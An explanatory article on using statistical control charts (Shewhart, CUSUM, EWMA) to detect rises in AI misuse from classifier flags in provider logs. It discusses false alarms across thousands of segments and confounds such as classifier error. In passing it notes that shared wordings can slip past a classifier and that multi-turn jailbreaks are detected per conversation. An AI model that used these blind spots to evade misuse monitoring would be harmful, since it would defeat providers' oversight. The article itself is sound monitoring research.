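# Control Charts for Detecting Rises in AI Misuse, and the False-Alarm Problem Across Many Subgroups

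## What is being counted in AI logs, and what is a control chart?

A control chart plots a count or measurement over time against limits that mark the range expected from ordinary variation. A point outside the limits is a reason to look for a cause. Factories have used these charts since the 1920s, and health services later adopted them to monitor infections and bad outcomes.

AI providers, the companies that run models such as Claude or Gemini, keep logs of conversations and use automatic classifiers to mark some of them as harmful. A provider can chart the number marked each day. If people start using a model for a new kind of fraud or spam, the daily count should rise, perhaps well before anyone understands why. But a provider that splits its traffic by country, account type and topic has thousands of these counts to chart, and each will sometimes jump by chance.

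Xie (2026) made the general case for this kind of monitoring in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, a short discussion piece without data. Every completed interaction gets a score for some property such as safety, a statistic summarises the scores so far, and an alarm goes off when the statistic passes a threshold. Staff might then audit the system, review cases by hand or suspend a feature. There seems to be no published trial of control charts on AI misuse logs.

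### From conversation to count

The counting starts with a classifier, a program that checks whether a conversation breaks the provider's rules. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each a Claude model prompted or fine-tuned to detect one type of harm during the conversation. Google DeepMind's plans also include classifiers, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists ones that output a harm probability score. The provider picks a cutoff that turns each score into a yes or a no, and a yes is called a flag.

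A provider can directly measure the flag rate, the share of conversations that the classifier flags. But it wants to know the harmful-use rate, the share of conversations in which someone uses the system for harm. Classifiers miss some harm and flag some innocent text, so the two rates differ, and one can change without the other.

Each conversation also has a country, an account type (free, paid, business) and a topic. A segment is all the traffic that shares one of these labels or a combination of them, such as free accounts in Brazil asking for marketing copy. Counting a segment's flags each day or week gives one series. The provider also has to count its conversations, because flags double when traffic doubles, even if users behave as before.

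Take an invented provider, whose round numbers will recur. It handles 100,000 conversations a day and its classifier flags 100 of them, a flag rate of 0.1%. It divides its traffic by 20 countries, 5 account types and 40 prompt categories. Real traffic is lumpy, but if this provider's were spread evenly, the segments would look like this:

| Segment | Number of series | Conversations per day in each | Flags per day in each |
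|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1 | 100,000 | 100 |
| One account type | 5 | 20,000 | 20 |
| One country | 20 | 5,000 | 5 |
| One prompt category | 40 | 2,500 | 2.5 |
| One country, account type and category together | 4,000 | 25 | 0.025 |

Pairs, such as one country with one category, add another 1,100 series, for a total of 5,166. In the smallest segments, a flag appears about once every 40 days.

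The numbers have to be invented because providers publish so little of this data. Anthropic (2026) reports half-yearly totals of banned accounts rather than daily flag rates. It gives 11.4 million bans for January to June 2026, and an earlier edition of the same page (Anthropic, 2026) gives 1.45 million for the previous half-year. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of this nearly eightfold rise came from more misuse, how much from better detection, and how much from scripts registering accounts in bulk.

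### Why chart rates when classifiers already judge each conversation?

Providers monitor accounts as well as conversations. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes the usual practice as combining a user's flags into a figure, such as a violation rate, to identify harmful users. A chart across users is for cases where no single user stands out.

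Suppose somebody posts a working recipe for phishing emails on a forum, and forty people try it once each on the same day, so that each account gets one flag. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic generally does not remove an account over one violation, so reviewing accounts one at a time might lead to no action against any of the forty. But the invented provider's daily total rises from 100 flags to 140. If flags arrive independently, a daily count that averages 100 usually falls between 80 and 120, so a count of 140 is very unusual.

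Misuse is harder to detect when no conversation looks harmful by itself. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website, which could be software testing or could be a click farm defrauding advertisers. A chart of flags would miss this abuse because no conversation is flagged. The abuse might still cause a jump in the number of conversations in one prompt category, so a provider that wanted to catch it would need to chart volumes too. That doubles the number of charts, and volumes also rise for many harmless reasons.

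### Clio, or where prompt categories come from

Account records include the country and account type, but somebody has to define the prompt categories. Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in December 2024, is the published example of doing this at scale. It sorts conversations into a hierarchy of topics without anyone having to read them.

Clio works in five stages. First, it extracts attributes of each conversation, such as topic, language and number of turns, using a language model for those that can't simply be counted. Second, it converts each topic description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It then sorts the embeddings into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres. Third, a model uses sample conversations from each cluster to write a title and summary. Fourth, Clio arranges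 the clusters in a hierarchy, with thousands of narrow clusters grouped under a few dozen broad ones. Fifth, analysts browse the result as a tree or a map, and can colour the clusters by size, growth rate or safety-classifier score.

The sorting seems accurate enough to use for counting. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They estimated that a run of 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, so the invented provider could sort a whole day's traffic for under $50.

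To protect privacy, ordinary Clio runs discard clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of the threshold. At that threshold, a daily run would discard the invented provider's smallest segments, which have 25 conversations a day. Anthropic's safety runs skip this threshold, and a small number of authorised staff can trace their results back to accounts. Clio does not support analysis by geography, so the country label would have to come from another source.

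Tamkin and colleagues report three safety uses of Clio, one of which is finding coordinated misuse. In one large cluster that Clio found, many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Other clusters led staff to a group of accounts using the same complex prompt for sexual role-play, and to accounts that resold access to Claude. Anthropic took no automatic action based on these clusters, and staff reviewed each one by hand before acting.

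Anthropic has also used Clio to monitor launches and major events, when it is hard to know in advance what to look for. It ran Clio on conversations in which Claude operated a computer, after releasing that ability in October 2024, and on political conversations before that year's US elections. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) plots the frequency of election-related conversations over the weeks before the vote, and puts their share of all use at under 0.5%, rising to just over 1%. Around two-thirds of them asked Claude to explain or analyse politics, and only a small proportion broke the rules. A prompt category can therefore double in size with hardly any misuse in it, so a rise on a chart of volumes may not reflect a rise in misuse.

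The remaining use is checking the classifiers. A model gave each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with its flag rate. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged résumé advice, ordinary security programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content. A segment's flag rate therefore depends partly on how often the classifier makes mistakes on that kind of content.

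Clio is still not a change detector. It groups a sample of conversations, and an analyst can't tell which growth to take seriously from a map coloured by growth rate. A cluster that goes from 4 conversations to 8 has the same growth rate as one that goes from 4,000 to 8,000, but only the first increase could easily be chance. Each run also builds its clusters from its own sample, so Monday's clusters need not match Tuesday's. To chart a category, a provider has to fix the list of categories and assign new conversations to it. Anthropic has done this for economic research. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) used Clio to match conversations to tasks from O\*NET, a US government catalogue of what people do at work. The drawback of a fixed list is that a truly new kind of abuse has no category of its own, so those conversations end up scattered across categories or in the wrong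 one.

Most published work with Clio since then has also been economic, and by July 2026 Anthropic (2026) had published six Economic Index reports. In August 2025 the company still listed Clio among its methods for monitoring harmful traffic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a chart of harm. It combined classifiers with Clio's clustering to look for conversations that might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, a rate not far from the invented provider's flag rate.

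Sharma and colleagues also plotted monthly rates over about a year and saw a sharp increase around June 2025. They looked back at the whole year at once, without a baseline or alarm rule. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, they had to use conversations users had rated with a thumbs up or down, and they could not tell whether the conversations had changed or the people leaving ratings had. A provider could avoid some of these problems by storing daily counts, which take up almost no space and contain no text. But when it replaces its classifier, it can't recount conversations it has deleted.

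### Shewhart's chart

Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out a rule for factories to decide when a rise is more than chance. Quality Digest's *Shewhart's Great Discovery* (2024) traces the first control chart to an internal memo of 16 May 1924, and his book followed in 1931. SAS's *Uses of Shewhart Charts* explains that the method starts from the fact that every manufacturing process varies even when nothing is wrong with it, and that an engineer can measure how much. Shewhart attributed this everyday variation to common causes. A worn tool or a bad batch of material is a special cause, and a control chart helps engineers distinguish special causes from common ones.

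IEEE's *Control charts* describes a standard layout in which a centre line marks the process average and limits are drawn three standard deviations above and below it. (The standard deviation measures how far a typical point strays from the average.) On a chart of flags, the centre line is the baseline, the rate that the provider expects when nothing has changed. The provider usually sets it from a stretch of past days that it believes were normal. If a spam ring was busy throughout those days, its flags are part of the baseline and the chart will not show them as a rise.

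A false alarm is an alarm when nothing has changed. The average run length, or ARL, is the expected time until the first false alarm. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the lifespan of a monitor before somebody has to reset it. Detection delay is the time from a real change to its alarm. If τ is the time of the alarm and τ\* is the last period before the change, the ARL is the expected value of τ when no change ever comes, and the expected delay is the average of τ − τ\* over the cases where the alarm comes after the change. An alarm in the first period after τ\* therefore has a delay of one period.

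A provider wants a long ARL and a short delay, but on a given chart, improving one worsens the other. Over ten days at the invented provider, the true average is 100 flags a day through day 5 and 120 from day 6 on.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 96 | 108 | 113 | 91 | 102 | 117 | 109 | 124 | 118 | 133 |

With an alarm at any count above 110, the provider gets a false alarm on day 3, resets the chart, and catches the real rise on day 6. Raising the limit to 120 removes the false alarm but delays detection until day 8, and a limit of 130 delays it until day 10. No limit on a single day's count can classify both day 3 and day 7 correctly, because the count on day 7, during the rise, was 109, lower than on day 3, before the rise began.

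Ten days prove little, but the long-run averages are easy to work out if flags arrive independently of one another, so that the counts follow the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events:

| Alarm when flags exceed | Average days to a false alarm (ARL) | Average delay in days after a rise to 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 7 | 1.2 |
| 120 | 44 | 2.1 |
| 130 | about 580 | 5.9 |

For a single chart, this trade-off looks good. Raising the alarm threshold from 110 to 130 makes false alarms about 85 times rarer and the delay about five times longer. At 20 extra flags a day, roughly 120 extra flagged conversations accumulate before the alarm, instead of 25. A provider can probably tolerate that for spam, but it shouldn't rely on a chart of daily totals to catch much worse misuse.

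The smallest segments don't allow such a choice of limits. If a segment averages 0.025 flags a day, its chart can raise an alarm at every flag, about once in 40 days, or only when two flags fall on the same day, which happens by chance about once in nine years.

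## How do Shewhart and CUSUM charts detect a rise in a rare event, and how fast?

Factories usually set Shewhart limits with a formula. Counts that follow the Poisson distribution have a variance equal to their mean, so a count that averages m has a standard deviation of √m, and the usual limits are m ± 3√m. For the invented provider's 100 flags a day, the limits are 70 and 130. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) gives a version for rates, λ ± 3√(λ/k), where λ is the expected number of events per unit inspected and k is the number of units. A provider would need this version because traffic varies. If a unit is 1,000 conversations, λ is 1, and the limits tighten on busy days, when k is larger. For a proportion p of n conversations, the limits are p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n). On a day with 100,000 conversations, they are 0.07% and 0.13%, which again correspond to 70 and 130 flags.

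Why three standard deviations? Maghsoodloo, in notes on quality control, gives the reason: a point from a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, falls outside them only 0.27% of the time. Half of those points are above the upper limit, so a chart that watches only for rises should give a false alarm about once in 740 days. But flag counts aren't normally distributed, and the fewer there are, the worse the approximation gets. Exact Poisson probabilities for the invented provider's series look like this:

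| Series | Average flags a day | Upper three-sigma limit | Lowest count that raises an alarm | Actual days to a false alarm (ARL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 130 | 131 | about 580 |
| One account type | 20 | 33.4 | 34 | about 370 |
| One country | 5 | 11.7 | 12 | about 180 |
| One prompt category | 2.5 | 7.2 | 8 | about 240 |
| One country, account type and category together | 0.025 | 0.5 | 1 | about 40 |

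SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for c and u Control Charts* explains that when the mean is small, the Poisson distribution has a long tail towards high counts, so symmetric limits leave too much of that tail above the upper limit. Levinson (2012), in *Are Your Attribute Control Charts Obsolete?*, says as a rule of thumb that the normal approximation works best when at least about 4 to 6 events are expected. That threshold seems too low here, because at 5 flags a day, false alarms come four times as often as the formula predicts.

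Calculating the limit directly from the Poisson distribution fixes this, and any spreadsheet can do it. The false-alarm rate still won't match a target exactly, because counts are whole numbers and no limit can fall between two of them. For a country that averages 5 flags a day, alarming at 13 or more flags gives a false alarm about every 500 days, and alarming at 14 or more gives one about every 1,400 days.

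### Adding up the evidence

A Shewhart chart also uses each day's count only once and then discards it, a weakness that better limits don't fix. In the ten-day example, the true average rose from 100 to 120 on day 6, and the next four counts were 117, 109, 124 and 118. No single one of these counts is unusual, but four in a row at that level are much harder to attribute to chance.

The statistician E. S. Page published a chart in 1954 that uses the whole run. It's called CUSUM, for cumulative sum. Each day the provider calculates how strongly the count favours a raised rate over the baseline, adds this to a running sum, and sets the sum back to zero if it goes negative:

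Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), starting from S₀ = 0, with an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold h.

The evidence ℓₜ is a log-likelihood ratio. To get it, take the probability of today's count if the rate has risen, divide by its probability if nothing has changed, and take the logarithm. Under the Poisson distribution, the probability of x flags with mean m is e^(−m) · m^x / x!. Let a be the baseline and b the raised rate. The factorials cancel in the ratio, which leaves (b/a)^x · e^(−(b − a)), so that

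ℓ = x ln(b/a) − (b − a).

With a = 100 and b = 120, each flag adds 0.182 to the sum and each day subtracts 20, so the sum rises on days with at least 110 flags. A day with 124 flags is about 14 times as probable at an average of 120 as at an average of 100, and it adds 2.6, the natural logarithm of 14.

*Likelihood-Based EWMA Charts for Monitoring Poisson Count Data With Time-Varying Sample Sizes* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues) gives the amount to add to the CUSUM each day when traffic varies, x ln(θ₁/θ₀) − n(θ₁ − θ₀), where x is the day's number of flags, n is its number of conversations, and θ₀ and θ₁ are the baseline and raised flag rates. If traffic and flags both double from their baseline levels, the sum goes down because the flag rate hasn't risen.

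A provider can also update the sum after every conversation instead of every day. Each conversation is then a Bernoulli trial, either flagged or not. A flagged conversation adds ln(p₁/p₀), and an unflagged one adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is slightly negative. For a rise in the flag rate from p₀ = 0.1% to p₁ = 0.2%, a flag adds 0.693 and any other conversation subtracts 0.001, so one flag offsets about 690 unflagged conversations. A day's total is almost identical to the Poisson figure, but the provider doesn't have to decide how many days to group together in a segment with one flag every 40 days. *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates* (2008) recommended the Bernoulli CUSUM for rare health events such as congenital malformations for much the same reason.

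Here is the daily version on the ten days from before, with a = 100 and b = 120:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 96 | 108 | 113 | 91 | 102 | 117 | 109 | 124 | 118 | 133 |
| Evidence ℓ | −2.5 | −0.3 | +0.6 | −3.4 | −1.4 | +1.3 | −0.1 | +2.6 | +1.5 | +4.2 |
| Sum S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

The high count on day 3 raises the sum a little, and day 4 cancels the increase. The sum climbs from day 6 and triggers an alarm on day 10 with a threshold of 6.9. A Shewhart chart with its limit at 130 also raises an alarm on day 10, because that day's count is 133. If the count had been 119, the CUSUM would still have reached 7.0 and raised an alarm, but the Shewhart chart would not have.

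The provider has to choose b and h. The rate b sets the design shift, which is the size of rise the chart is tuned to detect, and therefore the break-even count. A small design shift puts the break-even count just above the baseline, so modest rises accumulate. The threshold h sets how much evidence is needed for an alarm. As with a Shewhart limit, raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection.

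### In what sense is CUSUM the best chart?

Papers often call CUSUM optimal, but the theorems supporting this use a specific criterion. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, compared all charts whose ARL is at least γ and defined the best as the one with the shortest worst-case delay. The worst case is taken over both the time of the change and the counts before it. For a CUSUM, it occurs when those counts leave the sum at zero just as the rise begins.

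Lorden proved that the ratio of the delay of Page's CUSUM chart to the best possible delay approaches 1 as γ grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that the chart is exactly optimal for any γ. Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, proved this differently, by showing that CUSUM is the best reply to an opponent who picks the time of the change by a certain random rule.

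An idea from Lorden's proof explains where thresholds come from. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes it as a way to build change detectors from one-sided hypothesis tests. Suppose the provider starts a new test every morning, and each test succeeds if the counts since that morning ever become γ times as probable under the raised rate as under the baseline. When nothing has changed, each test succeeds with probability at most 1/γ. Successful tests therefore start, on average, no more than once in γ days, and the average wait for the first success is at least γ days. A CUSUM with threshold ln γ raises its alarm as soon as any of these tests succeeds, so a threshold of ln 1,000 = 6.9 guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000 days.

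The same logic gives the speed. After the change, the sum climbs each day by an average of

I = b ln(b/a) − (b − a),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart. A sum that has to reach ln(ARL) and climbs by I a day takes about ln(ARL)/I days. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out the matching lower bound: as the ARL grows, no chart of any kind can have a shorter worst-case delay than this to a first approximation. That is a useful thing to know, since nobody at the provider needs to hope that a cleverer chart would find the same rise in the same counts in half the time.

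The theorems assume that the counts are independent, that the provider knows both the baseline and the raised rate, and that the rate jumps once and stays up. None of these assumptions will hold exactly for AI logs, and independence may matter most. Bourke (2021), in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*, tested charts on events that were moderately more clustered than a Poisson process would produce. A chart designed to have an ARL of 300 events had an ARL of 98.

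Lorden's criterion also measures the worst-case delay, while most users care about the typical delay after a long quiet period. Bourke shows that other settings give a shorter typical delay than the textbook ones. The reduction is largest, at 10.5%, for small rises on charts with very frequent false alarms. For a doubling of the rate it is at most 3%, so a provider can reasonably keep the textbook settings.

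### Delays for the whole service

With an ARL of 1,000 days, ln(ARL) is 6.9. For the invented provider's total, I is 0.48 for a 10% rise, 1.88 for a 20% rise and 38.6 for a doubling. Dividing 6.9 by I gives delays of about 14 days for the 10% rise, 4 days for the 20% rise and a fraction of a day for the doubling, which a daily chart would detect on the first day.

A Shewhart chart with its limit at 130 is not quite a fair opponent, because its ARL is only about 580 days. Moving the limit to 132 brings the ARL to about 1,070. All of these delays are approximate averages in days, and each CUSUM is tuned to the rise that actually happens:

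| Rise in flags a day | Shewhart, alarm above 130 | Shewhart, alarm above 132 | CUSUM, ln(ARL)/I | CUSUM, finer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 110 | 36 | 55 | 14 | 11 |
| 100 to 120 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 100 to 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a 10% rise, or 10 extra flags a day, about 110 extra flagged conversations accumulate before the CUSUM alarm, compared with 550 before the Shewhart alarm. CUSUM has no advantage if the rate doubles, because any sensible chart detects that the same day.

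The last column allows for the resets at zero and for the sum jumping past its threshold instead of landing on it. Its figures are lower because the safe threshold of 6.9 is higher than it needs to be. On the chart tuned to a 10% rise, that threshold would put false alarms roughly 6,000 days apart, and a threshold of about 5 is enough to keep them 1,000 days apart. Software can find the right threshold. Knoth's *pois.cusum.arl*, a function for the statistics language R, calculates ARLs by treating the sum as a Markov chain, a process that moves between a fixed set of levels with known probabilities.

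About one in ten charts with an ARL of 1,000 days gives a false alarm within its first 100 days, because the time to a false alarm varies roughly as much as the wait for a rare dice roll. Some designs are even less consistent. Zhou, Zou and colleagues found that when traffic varies, several published charts reach their intended average through a mixture of very short and very long runs, and early false alarms make staff trust later alarms less.

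### Delays for one segment

If a series averages 1 flag a day and doubles to 2, I is only 0.39 and the formula gives a delay of about 18 days. Bourke's exact calculations give a shorter delay. With an ARL of 1,000 events, or 1,000 days at the original rate, a doubling takes 23 events on average to detect, which is 11.5 days at 2 a day. For a 50% rise, the formula gives 64 days and Bourke's table gives 31. The formula correctly shows that smaller rises take longer to detect, but for small series it overstates the delay by half or more.

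The CUSUM chart is still a good deal better than a Shewhart chart, which either gives too many false alarms or detects the doubling too slowly. A Shewhart chart with its alarm set at 5 flags detects the doubling in about 19 days but gives a false alarm about every 270 days. Raising the limit to 6 flags increases the average time between false alarms to about 1,700 days, but detection then takes 60 days.

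Bourke's tables count in events, so they work for a series of any size once somebody converts events into days. They also apply to the conversation-by-conversation chart as long as the baseline is no more than about 0.5%, and the invented provider's is 0.1%. For a doubling:

| Flags a day, before and after | Days to a false alarm (ARL) | Flags from the rise to the alarm | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
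| 2.5 to 5 (one prompt category) | 800 | 26 | about 5 |
| 1 to 2 | 1,000 | 23 | about 11.5 |
| 0.025 to 0.05 (smallest segments) | 1,000 | 7.5 | about 150 |

The charts in the smallest segments need fewer flags only because their ARL of 1,000 days spans just 25 flags. Their 150-day delay is also hardly early warning. They detect a tenfold rise sooner, after about 3 flags and 12 days. CUSUM makes good use of sparse data, but the rate at which flags arrive still limits how fast it can detect a rise.

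Because of the logarithm in the formula, making false alarms much rarer adds only a moderate delay to detection. In Bourke's tables, raising the ARL 80-fold, from 25 events to 2,000, raises the number of flags needed to detect a doubling 3.5-fold, from 7.5 to 26.4. Any correction for running thousands of charts will depend on this tradeoff.

### When the rise is not the one the chart was built for

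The provider can't know in advance how big the next rise will be, but a moderate mismatch between the chart's tuning and the actual rise does little harm. By the same finer estimate, a chart tuned to a 10% rise in the total detects a 20% rise in about 4 days, instead of 3.5 with the right tuning. A chart tuned to 20% detects a 10% rise in about 15 days instead of 11. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the general rule that tuning for small shifts slows the reaction to large ones and vice versa. Tuning for too large a rise is the worse error. On a chart tuned to a doubling, the break-even count is 144 flags, and after a rise to 110, nearly every day's count stays below that. Such a chart would take over three years to raise an alarm, however low its threshold.

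Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, saw a milder case when they simulated a fall of 0.6 standard deviations in a performance measure. A chart tuned to 1.2 standard deviations took 26 days to detect the fall, and one tuned to 2 took 184. Some of that gap is due not to tuning but to the slower chart's lower false-alarm rate, with false alarms twenty times further apart (8,197 days against 404). It seems wise to tune for the smallest rise that staff would investigate.

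A provider that doesn't want to choose a single design shift can use the generalised likelihood ratio chart, which Xie, Zou and colleagues describe. It calculates the sum for every possible size of rise and keeps the largest. This usually means going back over past data at each step, so in practice people limit it to a recent window. Running two or three CUSUMs with different design shifts is a substitute that takes less computation but causes some extra false alarms.

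Shewhart charts are better than CUSUM charts at detecting brief rises. Suppose that forty people try the phishing recipe on one day and then stop, so that the average is 140 for that day only. A Shewhart chart with its limit at 132 has about a 74% chance of catching the rise. On a CUSUM tuned to a 10% rise, a count of 140 adds 3.3 to a sum that needs to reach about 5. If the sum was near zero before, it falls back over the next week without an alarm. According to a theorem described in the survey, the Shewhart chart has the highest possible probability of raising an alarm at the moment of the change, for a given rate of false alarms. Plenty of abuse comes in one-day bursts, so it makes sense to run both charts on the important series.

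A misuse method that spreads by word of mouth would probably look more like a slow rise than a sudden jump. If the average total rises by 1 flag a day from a baseline of 100, then, ignoring random variation, the CUSUM tuned to a 10% rise doesn't start to climb until the average passes its break-even of 105. It crosses its threshold on about day 15, when the rate is already 15% above the baseline.

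The survey describes charts for changes that arrive in phases of unknown length. These charts take the maximum over the possible lengths, but someone still has to specify what each phase looks like. A simpler precaution is to keep the baseline fixed. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, note that machine-learning users of CUSUM, who know it as the Page–Hinkley test, mostly use the average of all observations so far as the baseline. During a slow rise, that average rises too and hides part of the change.

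### Two other ways to weight the evidence

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, keeps a smoothed version of the series:

Zₜ = λXₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁,

where Xₜ is today's count or rate and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.1, today's count has a weight of 10%, yesterday's 9%, and one from three weeks ago about 1%. At λ = 1 it is a Shewhart chart. An alarm comes when Z exceeds the baseline by some multiple of its own standard deviation. Small values of λ suit small shifts, and Zhou, Zou and colleagues suggest 0.05 to 0.2. Its appeal is that the plotted line is an estimate of the current rate, which is easier to explain to a manager than a sum of log-likelihood ratios.

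The Shiryaev–Roberts chart is closer to CUSUM. At any moment, the CUSUM sum is the evidence for a rise since the single most suspicious start day. The Shiryaev–Roberts chart adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible start days instead:

Tₜ = (1 + Tₜ₋₁) · e^(ℓₜ), starting from T₀ = 0.

Before any change, the expected value of T equals the number of days monitored, so an alarm threshold of 1,000 guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000 days. Shiryaev–Roberts charts with a well-chosen starting value come slightly closer to the theoretical optimum than CUSUM on a less pessimistic measure of delay, which averages over the counts before the change. The difference is too small to decide which chart a provider should use, since the provider's baseline is an estimate.

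### CUSUM charts on deployed AI models

People already use CUSUM to monitor AI, mostly to check whether a model still works. Franck and colleagues use a Bernoulli CUSUM to monitor calibration, which is whether events given a 70% probability, for example, happen about 70% of the time. After each prediction, the chart compares the probability of the actual outcome under the model's stated probability and under a distorted version of it, then adds the log of the ratio to a running total.

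They tried it on a neural network that sorts small photographs into vehicles and animals. They trained and recalibrated the network without any planes or birds, then showed it 8,000 images of the familiar kinds followed by 2,000 of planes and birds. With a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 per image, the chart gave no alarm during the first 8,000 images, then gave one after 47 images of planes and birds.

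That is fast, but the switch to new kinds was total, and the authors expect a longer delay if new kinds turn up intermittently. They also ran four charts, each tuned to a different distortion. Two detected the loss of calibration and two missed it. One of the charts that missed it was tuned to predictions that were too timid, while the network's were too extreme. This is the same problem as choosing a design shift, except that here the wrong choice can mean no alarm at all.

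Prathapan and colleagues monitored a model that looks for cancer in mammograms. They fed it 100 exams a day from women known not to have cancer and charted its specificity, the share it correctly cleared. After 60 days they began running the images through a noise filter, which raised average specificity from 83.7% to 87.6%, a shift of about one and a half standard deviations. Over 1,000 repetitions, a chart tuned to a shift of one standard deviation detected the change in about 4 days on average, with false alarms about 990 days apart. A lower threshold cut the delay to 3 days and the time between false alarms to 285 days.

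These figures are close to what theory predicts, which suggests the arithmetic is right. The false-alarm figures are less reliable because they are extrapolated from quiet periods of only 60 days.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM within single conversations to detect jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. It gives each turn a risk score based on the model's internal state and accumulates the scores. On three test sets, it raised an alarm a little over one turn before the model complied. Each alarm concerns only one conversation, so it doesn't show whether such attempts are becoming more common.

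The calibration and mammography charts both had the right answer for every case. Franck and colleagues knew which photographs showed vehicles, and Prathapan and colleagues knew which women were free of cancer. A provider that charts flags on users' behaviour has only the classifier's output, so the sum climbs in the same way whether the classifier starts to make more mistakes or users start to do more harm.

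## What makes the flag rate rise when misuse has not?

A small change in a classifier's error rate can add more flags than a doubling of misuse. The arithmetic needs two properties of the classifier. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged. If p is the harmful-use rate, then

flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

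The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same equation for language models that grade other models' answers. Suppose that a service has 100,000 conversations a day, that 0.05% of them are harmful, and that its classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%:

| | Harmful conversations | Correct flags | False flags | All flags | Change in flags |
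|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 50 | 45 | 100 | 145 | |
| Misuse doubles | 100 | 90 | 100 | 190 | +31% |
| Specificity falls to 99.8% | 50 | 45 | 200 | 245 | +69% |
| Misuse doubles, sensitivity falls to 45% | 100 | 45 | 100 | 145 | none |

After the fall in specificity, the classifier still leaves 998 of every 1,000 harmless conversations unflagged, and a test on a few hundred examples would probably not detect the change. A chart would raise an alarm on the first day because the flag rate had risen, even though misuse had not. In the last row, misuse doubles but the chart stays flat, which could happen if users share a wording that gets past the classifier.

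Meta, which publishes more about its error rates than AI companies do, has had a similar fall in specificity. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives very briefly in late 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the company's detection of rare conversations to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

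False flags also slow the detection of real rises. In a prompt category with a fortieth of this traffic, a doubling of misuse raises flags from 3.6 to 4.7 a day, and the formula ln(ARL)/I gives a delay of 44 days for an ARL of 1,000 days. With no false flags, the formula would give 16 days. The formula overestimates the delay for all small series, so both figures are too high, but false flags clearly add weeks to the delay.

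### Launches, news and bans

A provider knows when it replaced its classifier, so a jump on that date is easy to explain. A new version of the chat model is a less obvious cause. If the classifier reads the model's replies as well as the user's messages, a model that explains its refusals at greater length might trigger more flags for the same requests.

Growth can change the mix of users, which can raise the flag rate even if nobody behaves differently. Suppose 10% of the invented provider's conversations are about computer security, and these produce half of its 100 daily flags, mostly false ones. If a new coding product raises computer security's share of conversations to 20% while total traffic stays the same, flags rise to 144 a day.

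News events can also raise the flag rate. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% of views in late 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes to real-world events. After a bombing, many people will presumably ask a chatbot how the bomb worked, and a weapons classifier may flag their questions.

A single account can also raise the flag rate. A script that sends 60 flagged requests in an afternoon takes the invented provider's total from 100 to 160, well above any sensible limit. Flags drop if the provider bans the account and rise again if the owner returns with ten new ones, so enforcement changes the series the provider is charting.

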